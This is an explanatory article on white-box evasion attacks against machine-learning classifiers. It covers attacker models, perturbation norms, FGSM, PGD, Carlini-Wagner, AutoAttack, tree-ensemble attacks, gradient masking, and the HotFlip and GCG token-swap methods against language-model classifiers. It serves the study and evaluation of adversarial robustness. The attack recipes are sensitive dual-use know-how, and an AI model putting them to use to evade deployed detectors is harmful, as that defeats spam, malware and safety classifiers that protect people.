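# White-box evasion attacks at test time and how vulnerability scales with model size

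## What is a white-box evasion attack, and what counts as vulnerability?

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The attacker alters only the input, not the model or its training data, for example by adding a few words to a spam email, some objects to a malicious PDF file, or a faint pattern to a photograph. The attack is white-box when the attacker knows the model's architecture and its parameters (the numbers set by training) and can therefore calculate which change will do the most damage. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example if its correct label has not changed, as when a classifier labels an altered image "speed limit" but a person still sees a stop sign.

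Spammers were among the first to use evasion attacks. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that inserting words typical of legitimate mail could defeat the linear classifiers in spam filters, which add up weighted evidence. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek reached similar results at about the same time. Later work showed that more flexible models were vulnerable too. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) used gradients to evade both small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Late in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues fooled deep networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial example".

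The smallest network in the 2013 experiments had five hidden neurons and about 500 parameters, while large language models now have billions of parameters. Whether that growth makes models easier or harder to fool depends on how developers train the model, how researchers measure its robustness, and how much computation the attacker and defender each use. The question also has to be stated carefully, because "vulnerable" and "large" both have several meanings.

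### The attacker

Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and the field still uses much the same scheme. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the official vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The current draft (Hamin et al., 2026), dated 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December, sorts attacks by type of learning method, by stage of the model's life cycle, and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the new edition concentrates on attacks against agentic systems and uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier editions used "AI". The definitions of access below follow the last final edition, from March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), unless another source is named.

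Biggio and colleagues assume a detector that computes a number g(x) for each file x and raises an alarm when the number is zero or more. Their attacker makes g(x) as low as she can within the limits on what she may change. If she stopped as soon as g(x) fell below zero, the defender could undo the attack by lowering the threshold slightly.

The limits on what an attacker can change are called the attacker's capability, and they depend on the task. Removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so the attacker may only add objects, up to a maximum number of keywords. A spammer might be limited by how many words he can alter before the message stops making sense.

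Biggio and colleagues describe two scenarios for what the attacker knows. With perfect knowledge, the attacker knows the features the classifier uses, the type of classifier, and the trained model itself. With limited knowledge, she knows the features and the type but has neither the trained parameters nor the training data. She collects similar data, labels it by querying the target if she can, and trains a surrogate model. She then attacks the surrogate, hoping the attack also works on the target. Against PDF detectors, attacks using a surrogate trained on 100 samples, a fifth as many as in the target's training set, worked almost as well as attacks with perfect knowledge.

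Perfect knowledge is roughly what people now call white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues, as well as Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, also include the training data in what a white-box attacker knows. This makes little difference for evasion, because anyone who has the trained model can compute its gradients without the training data. A black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and see the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

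Attacks differ in when they happen as well as in what the attacker can access. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Demontis and colleagues point out that this is harder to compute than evasion, because every change to a training example also changes the parameters that training produces, and the attacker has to account for that change. In an evasion attack, the parameters are fixed. Backdoor attacks require access at both stages, since the attacker puts a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to inputs at test time.

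### Score, loss, gradient and Lipschitz constant

Take a handwritten 3, scanned at 28 by 28 pixels. To a computer it is a list of 784 grey levels between 0 and 255, which Biggio and colleagues divide by 255 so that each lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier has to tell 3s from 7s. The simplest kind multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

g(x) = w·x + b

The result is the score. This classifier predicts 3 if the score is positive and 7 if it is negative. A classifier with more classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

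The loss converts the score into a measure of error. Demontis and colleagues use one of the simplest versions, −y·g(x), where y is +1 if the image is a 3 and −1 if it is a 7. An image of a 3 with a score of 1 has a loss of −1. If an attacker lowers the score to −0.5, the loss rises to 0.5 and the predicted label changes from 3 to 7.

The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. To do this she needs the input gradient, a list of 784 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel gets brighter. For a linear classifier and this loss, the gradient on a genuine 3 is the list of weights with the signs reversed, and it is the same for every 3. For a neural network, the gradient varies from image to image.

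Suppose every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and the score is 1. The attacker changes each pixel by 8 grey levels in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 784 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 1.23, and the classifier now outputs 7. Each pixel changes by only about 3 percent of the range from black to white, but all 784 changes lower the score, so their effects add up. This calculation ignores that a black pixel cannot get any darker, which would weaken the attack on a real scan.

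The Lipschitz constant limits this effect. It is the most the score can change per unit of change in the input, from any starting point. If we measure the change in the input by the largest change to any pixel, the constant in the example is 784 × 0.05, or 39.2. Dividing the score of 1 by this constant gives a safe distance of 1/39.2, or about 6.5 grey levels. No attack that changes each pixel by at most 6 levels can turn this 3 into a 7.

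The gradient and the Lipschitz constant carry much the same information for a linear classifier, but different information for a neural network. The gradient measures the slope at one image, and a network can be nearly flat there but steep a short distance away, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will change the output only slightly. A small Lipschitz constant does guarantee this, but its value depends on the network's steepest point, which may be far from any real image.

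### Norms and budgets

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Biggio and colleagues gave their digit attacker an L1 budget of 5000/255, meaning a total of 5,000 grey levels distributed across any pixels, enough to turn 19 black pixels white. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Demontis and colleagues tested L2 budgets up to 5 on handwritten digits, where 5 is the distance produced by turning 25 black pixels white. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so limiting it caps each pixel separately but lets the attacker change all of them.

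The choice of norm affects what the attack looks like. Under an L1 budget, the attacker does better by changing a few pixels a lot, and the result resembles salt-and-pepper noise. Under an L2 or L-infinity budget, the attacker usually spreads small changes over the whole image.

The budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. A common L-infinity budget for colour photographs is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the attacker can change all 150,528 values at once, and most people would have trouble spotting the difference.

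An attacker's change to the input must preserve the correct label, and keeping the norm of the change small is a simple way to make that likely. But many label-preserving changes have a large norm. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes almost every number in it. An attacker in the physical world can use such changes too. Norm limits work poorly for text, because words are discrete and swapping one can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

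### Why test with full knowledge?

Real attackers seldom compute gradients. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, so it is fair to ask how white-box tests are relevant to them.

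The usual answer is that it bounds what everyone else can do. Demontis and colleagues make this precise for perturbations small enough that the loss behaves like a straight line. Suppose an attacker with an L2 budget of epsilon takes her direction from a surrogate. The loss on the real target then rises by about

epsilon × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 when the surrogate is the target itself, which is the white-box case. A surrogate whose gradient is 60 degrees off does half the damage. Keeping the parameters secret therefore protects the model only as far as surrogates point the wrong way, and the 100-sample PDF experiment suggests that this may not be very far.

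A white-box test gives the worst case only if the attack comes close to finding the worst perturbation. An attack that searches poorly makes the model look more robust than it is. A white-box result also doesn't predict how often a deployed system will fail, because it doesn't account for how many people have the access and inclination to attack it.

Some attackers do have the parameters. Developers of open-weight models publish them, so anyone who downloads the files has white-box access. Attackers can also get similar access to a malware detector that runs on the customer's own machine by taking the software apart. If a company trains an open-weight model further and keeps the result private, attackers don't have its parameters, but they can use the original as a very good surrogate because the two models' gradients probably point in much the same direction.

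### Three ways to measure vulnerability

For a single input, the natural measure of vulnerability is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model err. It was 6.5 grey levels per pixel in the digit example, where the formula is exact. An attack on a neural network finds a perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist.

The other two measures fix a budget and count errors over a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model got right before the attack and gets wrong after it. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack flips 450 of them. Its robust accuracy is 45 percent and the attack success rate is 50 percent. Model B gets 800 right and the attack flips 360, for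 a robust accuracy of 44 percent and a success rate of 45 percent. Model B looks less vulnerable by attack success rate but more vulnerable by robust accuracy, purely because its clean accuracy is lower. This affects any comparison between small and large models, since larger models usually have higher clean accuracy.

Error at a single budget doesn't show how error changes as the budget grows, so Biggio and colleagues plot error against budget in what later work calls a security evaluation curve. The curve starts at the ordinary test error, where the budget is zero, and rises more slowly for more secure classifiers. Their PDF curves run from 0 to 50 added keywords and show the share of malicious files that the detector misses. A detector could catch every malicious file by flagging everything, so they fix the false alarm rate at 0.5 percent.

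The curve also relates the measures to each other, because its height at any budget is the share of test inputs whose smallest successful perturbation fits within that budget. Inputs the model already gets wrong count as having a perturbation of size zero. Two models' curves can cross, with one model more robust at 2/255 and the other at 16/255, so which model is more robust can depend on the budget.

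### What "size" means

Demontis and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Its input dimension is 784 (one input per pixel), its depth is two hidden layers, its width is 50 neurons per hidden layer, and it has about 42,000 parameters.

Width, depth, input size and parameter count do not grow in step. Doubling the width of both layers would roughly double the parameter count, while adding a third hidden layer of 50 neurons would increase it by only about 6 percent. Scanning the digits at 56 by 56 pixels would nearly quadruple the count without changing width or depth, and would also give the attacker four times as many pixels to change. More pixels allow a larger total change to the image, whatever the network. Moving every value by 8/255 amounts to an L2 distance of 0.88 on a 28-by-28 digit and about 12 on a 224-by-224 colour photograph. A study that enlarges the model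 and the images together therefore cannot be used to tell which one affected vulnerability. "Model size" most often means parameter count, and can be read that way unless another meaning is specified.

The fifth meaning, effective complexity, is how irregular a function the trained model computes, and it can change while every count stays the same. Demontis and colleagues trained one version of their 8-versus-9 network without regularisation and another with weight decay of 0.01, a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. They chose the settings so that the two versions would have similar accuracy on clean digits. Averaged over ten runs, the regularised network had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so their size doesn't explain the difference. Comparing a small network with a large one at the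 same weight decay can also confuse the effects of size and effective complexity, because the penalty may smooth the two networks to different degrees.

Gradient size alone doesn't show how vulnerable a classifier is, though. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms, such as an SVM and a neural network, and the classifier of 3s and 7s illustrates one reason. Halving every weight and the constant b halves the gradient, but it also halves the score, so the label and the smallest successful perturbation for every image are unchanged. Regularisation helps only when it shrinks the gradient by a larger factor than the score.

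## How does an attacker who knows the model find the perturbation?

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its loss and input gradient for any input she likes, so finding a perturbation becomes an optimisation problem. Write x for the clean input, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. Under a budget ε, the attacker tries to

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ being a valid input

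For a greyscale image, "valid" means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The attacker wants to change the label, but the label stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps, so it gives her no slope to follow. The loss, by contrast, changes smoothly and usually rises as the model gets closer to an error.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) build their defence on the same problem. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises the loss, and the developer looks for parameters that keep this maximum low.

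There are two common variants. A targeted attack picks a wrong class and pushes the model towards predicting it. A minimum-distance attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest δ that changes the label. For a neural network, no simple formula solves any of these problems, because the loss has many peaks. Practical attacks climb towards one peak, which may not be the highest.

### The best small perturbation

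Over a short enough distance the loss behaves like a straight line. Write sᵢ for the slope of the loss at pixel i, so that the input gradient is the list s = (s₁, …, s_d) for an image with d pixels. The rise in the loss is then slope times change, added up over the pixels:

L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) ≈ s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + … + s_dδ_d

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently between −ε and ε. She makes every term sᵢδᵢ as large as possible by moving each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(s), which raises the loss by ε(|s₁| + … + |s_d|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

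Under an L2 budget, the rise in loss depends on the angle between δ and the gradient s, as in the formula of Demontis and colleagues. The attacker therefore points δ along the gradient, with δ = ε·s/‖s‖₂, and the loss rises by ε‖s‖₂. Under an L1 budget, she uses the full ε to change only the pixel with the steepest slope.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To a first-order approximation, an attack of size ε in the Lp norm raises the loss by at most ε‖s‖_q, where s is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm, so L-infinity pairs with L1, and L2 pairs with itself. Keeping the perturbed input within its valid range can only reduce the rise.

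To see the rule at work, take the linear classifier of 3s and 7s again, this time with 784 weights of size 0.01 and a score of 1.5 on some 3. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2, or 51 grey levels. She moves every pixel in whichever direction lowers the score, which falls by

0.2 × 784 × 0.01 = 0.2 × 7.84 = 1.568

The new score is −0.068 and the classifier outputs 7. The L1 norm of the gradient is 7.84, and the calculation is exact because the classifier is linear.

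Suppose she instead tosses a coin to decide whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.2. Each pixel still shifts the score by 0.002, but about half of the shifts raise it and half lower it, so most of them cancel. The typical total shift (the standard deviation) is 0.002 × √784, or 0.056. To turn this 3 into a 7 by luck, the total shift would have to be about 27 standard deviations from its average. The deliberate perturbation shifts the score √784, or 28, times as far as random noise of the same size typically does.

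Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found the same gap in practice. They trained a neural network on digits with random noise added to every pixel, to try to make it more resistant to attack. It still misclassified 86.2 percent of attacked digits, compared with 89.4 percent for a similar network trained without the noise.

### Gradients of three classifiers

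These attacks require the gradient of the classifier's score, which Biggio and colleagues derive for three kinds of classifier. Their attacker tries to lower the score g(x) of a malicious file by changing the file in the direction opposite to the gradient, ∇g.

For a linear classifier, ∇g is simply the list of weights, w.

An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares x with stored training examples x₁, x₂ and so on. It measures similarity by k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting γ controls how fast it falls. The score is a weighted vote, g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b, where yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, and training sets the weights αᵢ. The gradient is

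∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

An attacker who follows the gradient downhill moves away from the malicious examples and towards the legitimate ones. Examples far from x contribute little to the gradient, because k is nearly zero for them. If x is far from every stored example, the whole gradient is nearly zero.

The third classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron passes its input through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Let aₖ be the output of hidden neuron k, vₖᵢ the weight from input i to that neuron, and wₖ the weight from the neuron to the final output. By the chain rule,

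∂g/∂xᵢ = g(x)(1 − g(x)) Σ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ) vₖᵢ

with the sum running over the hidden neurons. The factor g(x)(1 − g(x)) is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when the output is 0.999. When this network is very confident, then, its gradient almost vanishes. Deep networks need the same calculation repeated layer by layer. Software for training networks already does this (the procedure is called backpropagation), and it takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

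### Gradient descent with a density term

The algorithm of Biggio and colleagues starts from the original malicious sample. In each iteration, the attacker computes the gradient, rescales it to length 1, and takes a step of fixed size downhill. If the step takes her beyond the budget, she moves back to the edge of the permitted region. She stops when a step no longer lowers her objective by more than a tiny amount.

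Plain descent on g can get stuck. Training shapes the score only where there are training examples, and elsewhere g may be flat and still positive, so the attacker ends up far from any real data with a sample that the detector still flags. The remedy is a second term in the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples and estimates how densely they lie around x. Here k is again a similarity that falls with distance, h sets how quickly it falls, and λ sets the term's weight. Minimising F pulls the attack towards regions where legitimate samples are common and g is therefore likely to be negative. Biggio and colleagues call the density estimate the mimicry term. It also gives the attack a direction where g is almost flat, as it was for many malicious PDFs under their neural network.

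*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, likewise describes the mimicry term as a way to avoid poor local minima. The term also makes the attack's path less direct. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so plain descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the mimicry term only uses up budget.

In the digit experiment, the attacker changed an image of a 3 by a total of 10 grey levels per step for 500 steps. With λ = 0, the SVM reliably classified the result as a 7, though it hardly looked like one. With λ = 10, the result looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. This is a drawback if the attacker wants an adversarial example in the strict sense, because a person might no longer be sure that the correct label is 3. It doesn't matter to a malware author, because the file stays malicious whatever it resembles.

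### From one step to many

In late 2013, Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep networks using a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS. They minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance from the original image and the loss for a chosen wrong class, and repeated the optimisation with different weightings. This method found very small perturbations, but it was too slow to produce adversarial examples in bulk.

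The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a year later, needs a single gradient:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This perturbation is the best L-infinity perturbation under the straight-line calculation, and it uses the full size allowed. Only the sign of each slope matters, so a pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, no L-infinity attack of the same size can do better. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model on 3s and 7s from 1.6 to 99 percent.

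In a deep network the slope changes as the input changes, so FGSM is only an approximation, and there is mixed evidence on how accurate it is. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the straight line from each of 1,000 clean images to an adversarial version and found that the network's raw score for the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also report that the first-order term dominates in practice.

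By contrast, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Both can be true, because the loss can rise fairly steadily along a path with many small bends. But the gradient at the original image then only imperfectly indicates the best perturbation, so an attacker should do better by recomputing it along the way.

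Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry and colleagues repeat the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π stands for projection, which means moving to the nearest permitted point. For an L-infinity budget, projection is just clipping: any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any pixel outside the valid range goes back to black or white. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated FGSM steps. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget, and for a stronger attack they run PGD several times from different points and keep any success.

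PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did on two of their networks. Both had been trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. The network for small colour photographs, trained with a budget of 8 grey levels, classified 56.1 percent of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0 percent under seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, and 45.8 percent under 20 steps. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, the other network got 95.6 percent right under FGSM, 93.2 percent under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3 percent under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

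To test whether more restarts would keep finding perturbations with higher loss, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart, often nearly at right angles to each other, but their losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This evidence comes from repeated runs of one method, though, and perturbations with much higher loss could exist that PGD rarely finds.

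### The smallest perturbation

A fixed-budget attack doesn't show how close the nearest adversarial example is. Carlini and Wagner had addressed that question a year before the PGD paper, by improving on the L-BFGS approach. For a chosen target class t, their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′)

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pushes the image into class t. The main improvement is in the choice of f. The last step of a classifier usually converts raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Earlier attacks mostly used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of a class, which is also the usual training loss. Carlini and Wagner use the logits directly:

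f(x′) = max(Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Here Z_t is the logit of the target class and Z_other is the highest logit among the remaining classes. With κ = 0, f is positive until Z_t exceeds Z_other and zero afterwards, so the attack then only shrinks the perturbation. With a larger κ, the attack keeps raising Z_t relative to Z_other until the difference reaches κ.

They compared seven choices of f. The worst, cross-entropy, needed perturbations about three times as large as the best. Its slope was around 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and around 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly half a million times steeper. A constant c large enough to start the attack was therefore far too large later on, and the distance term had almost no effect on the optimisation. The difference between logits changes at a steadier rate, so one value of c can work throughout.

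The attack also differs from PGD in how it keeps pixels in the valid range. PGD clips them, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping abruptly changes the image they are updating. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and optimise over u. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping.

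They use a binary search to find the smallest c that still produces a misclassification. In the comparison of objectives, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimiser steps for each, which takes up to 200,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. They then round every pixel to a whole grey level. The perturbations are so small that rounding sometimes undoes them. When it does, they run a further search that changes one pixel at a time until the attack works again. The new attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent.

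### AutoAttack

By 2020 researchers had many attacks, but each needed settings chosen by hand, and a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning.

Two of the four are versions of PGD with an automatic step size, called APGD. Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout, regardless of how many steps remain or whether the loss is still rising. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted band, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. It halves the step size if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the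 best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far, so it searches widely at first and then more finely around that point.

The two versions of APGD maximize different losses. One uses cross-entropy, which has a weakness besides the one Carlini and Wagner found. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 10, 6 and 2. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any of the network's decisions, but it brings the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the same adversarial examples still exist.

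The other version uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid this, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(Z_y − Z_other) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

The loss is −(Z_y − Z_other)/(Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎), where Z_y is the logit of the correct class, Z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. In the example, it equals −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change this value because the factor cancels. The margin that Carlini and Wagner use grows with the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it as well.

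Across 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the best single setting of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84 percent. APGD with the same loss reduced it to 54.00 percent, and APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53 percent. The new loss, DLR, therefore helped much more than APGD's new step-size rule.

AutoAttack runs a targeted form of DLR against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On one network, targeting specific classes lowered robust accuracy from 48.41 to 35.93 percent.

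The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation, as Carlini and Wagner do. At each step it decides where to move by treating the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes, using only the model's scores. This black-box method belongs in a white-box test because someone who has the parameters can also do everything an outsider can, and random search still works where the gradient is zero.

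An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best of the four on each of 49 defended models. The largest gap was under 12 percentage points for APGD with DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. But on the colour-photograph network from Mądry and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy alone left 44.75 percent accuracy, and all four attacks together left 44.04 percent. The conjecture about PGD therefore held up well on the kind of network that prompted it but failed badly on some others.

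### Keywords and text tokens

The attacks so far assume that the attacker can change an input by any small amount in either direction. She has much less freedom against a PDF detector that counts keywords, because the counts are whole numbers and she can only add keywords. Biggio and colleagues express the second limit as the condition that no feature may fall below its original value. At each step, the attacker looks at the permitted neighbours of the current file, such as those with one more keyword of some type, and picks the one whose change is closest to the objective's downhill direction. She also checks that the objective falls, since adding a whole keyword may overshoot the minimum.

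A linear classifier's gradient never changes, so the attacker keeps adding the keyword with the largest weight in favour of "legitimate" until its count reaches the maximum of 100, then moves on to the next. In most cases the first keyword was /Linearized. The attacker can easily turn the new counts back into a working file, for example by inserting comments to raise the count for /Comment. This is harder when the features are overlapping sequences of bytes or characters, because one edit changes several of them at once.

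Text has a similar problem because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't change a token slightly and can only replace it with another. For a passage of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to swap a single token, too many to test one by one at every step.

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced a shortcut, originally for classifiers that read text character by character. Represent the token at position t as a list with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for all the others. A swap then changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the straight-line estimate of its effect is

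change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂x(t, new) − ∂L/∂x(t, old)

One forward and one backward pass give all the slopes, and so an estimate of the effect of every possible swap. Without the gradient, the attacker would need a forward pass for each swap, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. To change several characters, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps a handful of the most damaging sequences of swaps and extends each of them at every step. *White-to-Black* (2019) notes that the computation required grows with both the number of sequences kept and the number of steps.

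The estimate is rougher for text than for images. A linear approximation may predict the loss well when a pixel changes by 1 percent, but a token can only be replaced outright, and the resulting loss may be far from the prediction. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) applies to classifiers built on language models, therefore uses the gradient only to rank candidate substitutions. The attacker runs the model on promising candidates to compute their actual losses, uses those losses to choose a substitution, and repeats the process from the new text.

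### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether pixel 300 is darker than some threshold. Each result determines the next test until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Changing a pixel slightly usually doesn't change any test result, so the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds, so FGSM and PGD can't use it to choose a perturbation.

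An attacker with access to a tree-based model can read its thresholds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a direct method for a single tree, in which the attacker finds a nearby leaf with a different class, traces the path to it, and changes the features tested along that path.

Random forests and boosted trees are harder to attack because they add up the outputs of many trees, and a change that helps the attacker in one tree may hurt in another. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that even finding any input with a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses a tree ensemble to encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which every condition in a list must hold. Each condition becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and a large negative number if it fails,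 so the total is positive only for a solution to the puzzle.

Ensembles trained on real data are often easier than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Some variables record the answer to each question and others which leaf the input reaches in each tree. Constraints keep the answers consistent (a pixel below 0.3 is also below 0.5) and require the total score to change sign. If the solver finishes, it finds the exact smallest perturbation, but on one ensemble that they had hardened against attack, it was still running after a day. Their faster alternative repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score most, until the label flips.

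The attack in Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, starts with an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original. It represents each input by the list of leaves the input reaches, one per tree. All inputs with the same list get the same score and together fill a box, and finding the point in a box closest to the original is easy. At each step, the attack considers lists that differ from the current one in a single tree, keeps those whose inputs the model still misclassifies, and moves to the one whose box comes closest to the original. It stops when no such move brings it closer.

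On a digit classifier with 200 boosted trees for each of ten classes, this took 0.237 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact solver. The L-infinity perturbation was 2.07 times the minimum. Black-box attacks also work on trees, since they need only the model's outputs. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests random forests and boosted trees in cybersecurity with three of them, including HopSkipJump. On the digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's perturbations were 8.36 times the minimum. A test that relies on such attacks alone can make a tree ensemble look several times more robust than it is.

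## When does a robustness measurement mislead?

An attack can prove that a model is vulnerable on a particular image, because anyone can check the adversarial example, but it can't prove that the model is robust on that image. If PGD fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or PGD missed one, and the image counts towards robust accuracy in both cases. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. A model measured at 50 percent may score lower under a stronger attack.

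Testing more images doesn't rule out a successful attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker would be looking for it. The paper describes robustness as a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

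This matters even more when comparing two models. If attacks give upper bounds of 50 and 60 percent on the models' robust accuracy, either model could be the more robust one, because one bound may be much looser than the other.

### Gradient masking

The best-known cause of a loose bound is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients are useless to an attacker. A classifier that takes a single pixel x as input can illustrate this. Its raw score is 200(x − 0.5), which a sigmoid converts into the probability that the pixel is "light". The classifier labels the pixel "light" whenever x is above 0.5.

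| Pixel value x | Raw score | Output | Slope of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.51 | 2 | 0.88 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.009 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.0000004 |

A pixel at 0.6 is only 0.1 from the boundary, so an attacker with a budget of 0.15 can change the model's answer. But 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so it rounds the output to exactly 1 and the slope to exactly 0, and PGD doesn't move the pixel. The DLR loss avoids this problem. If we reduce the slope of the raw score from 200 to 2, the boundary is still at 0.5, but the slope of the output at 0.6 is about 0.5 and the same attack succeeds. The attacker can also follow the gradient of the raw score without changing the model, since that gradient is 200 everywhere.

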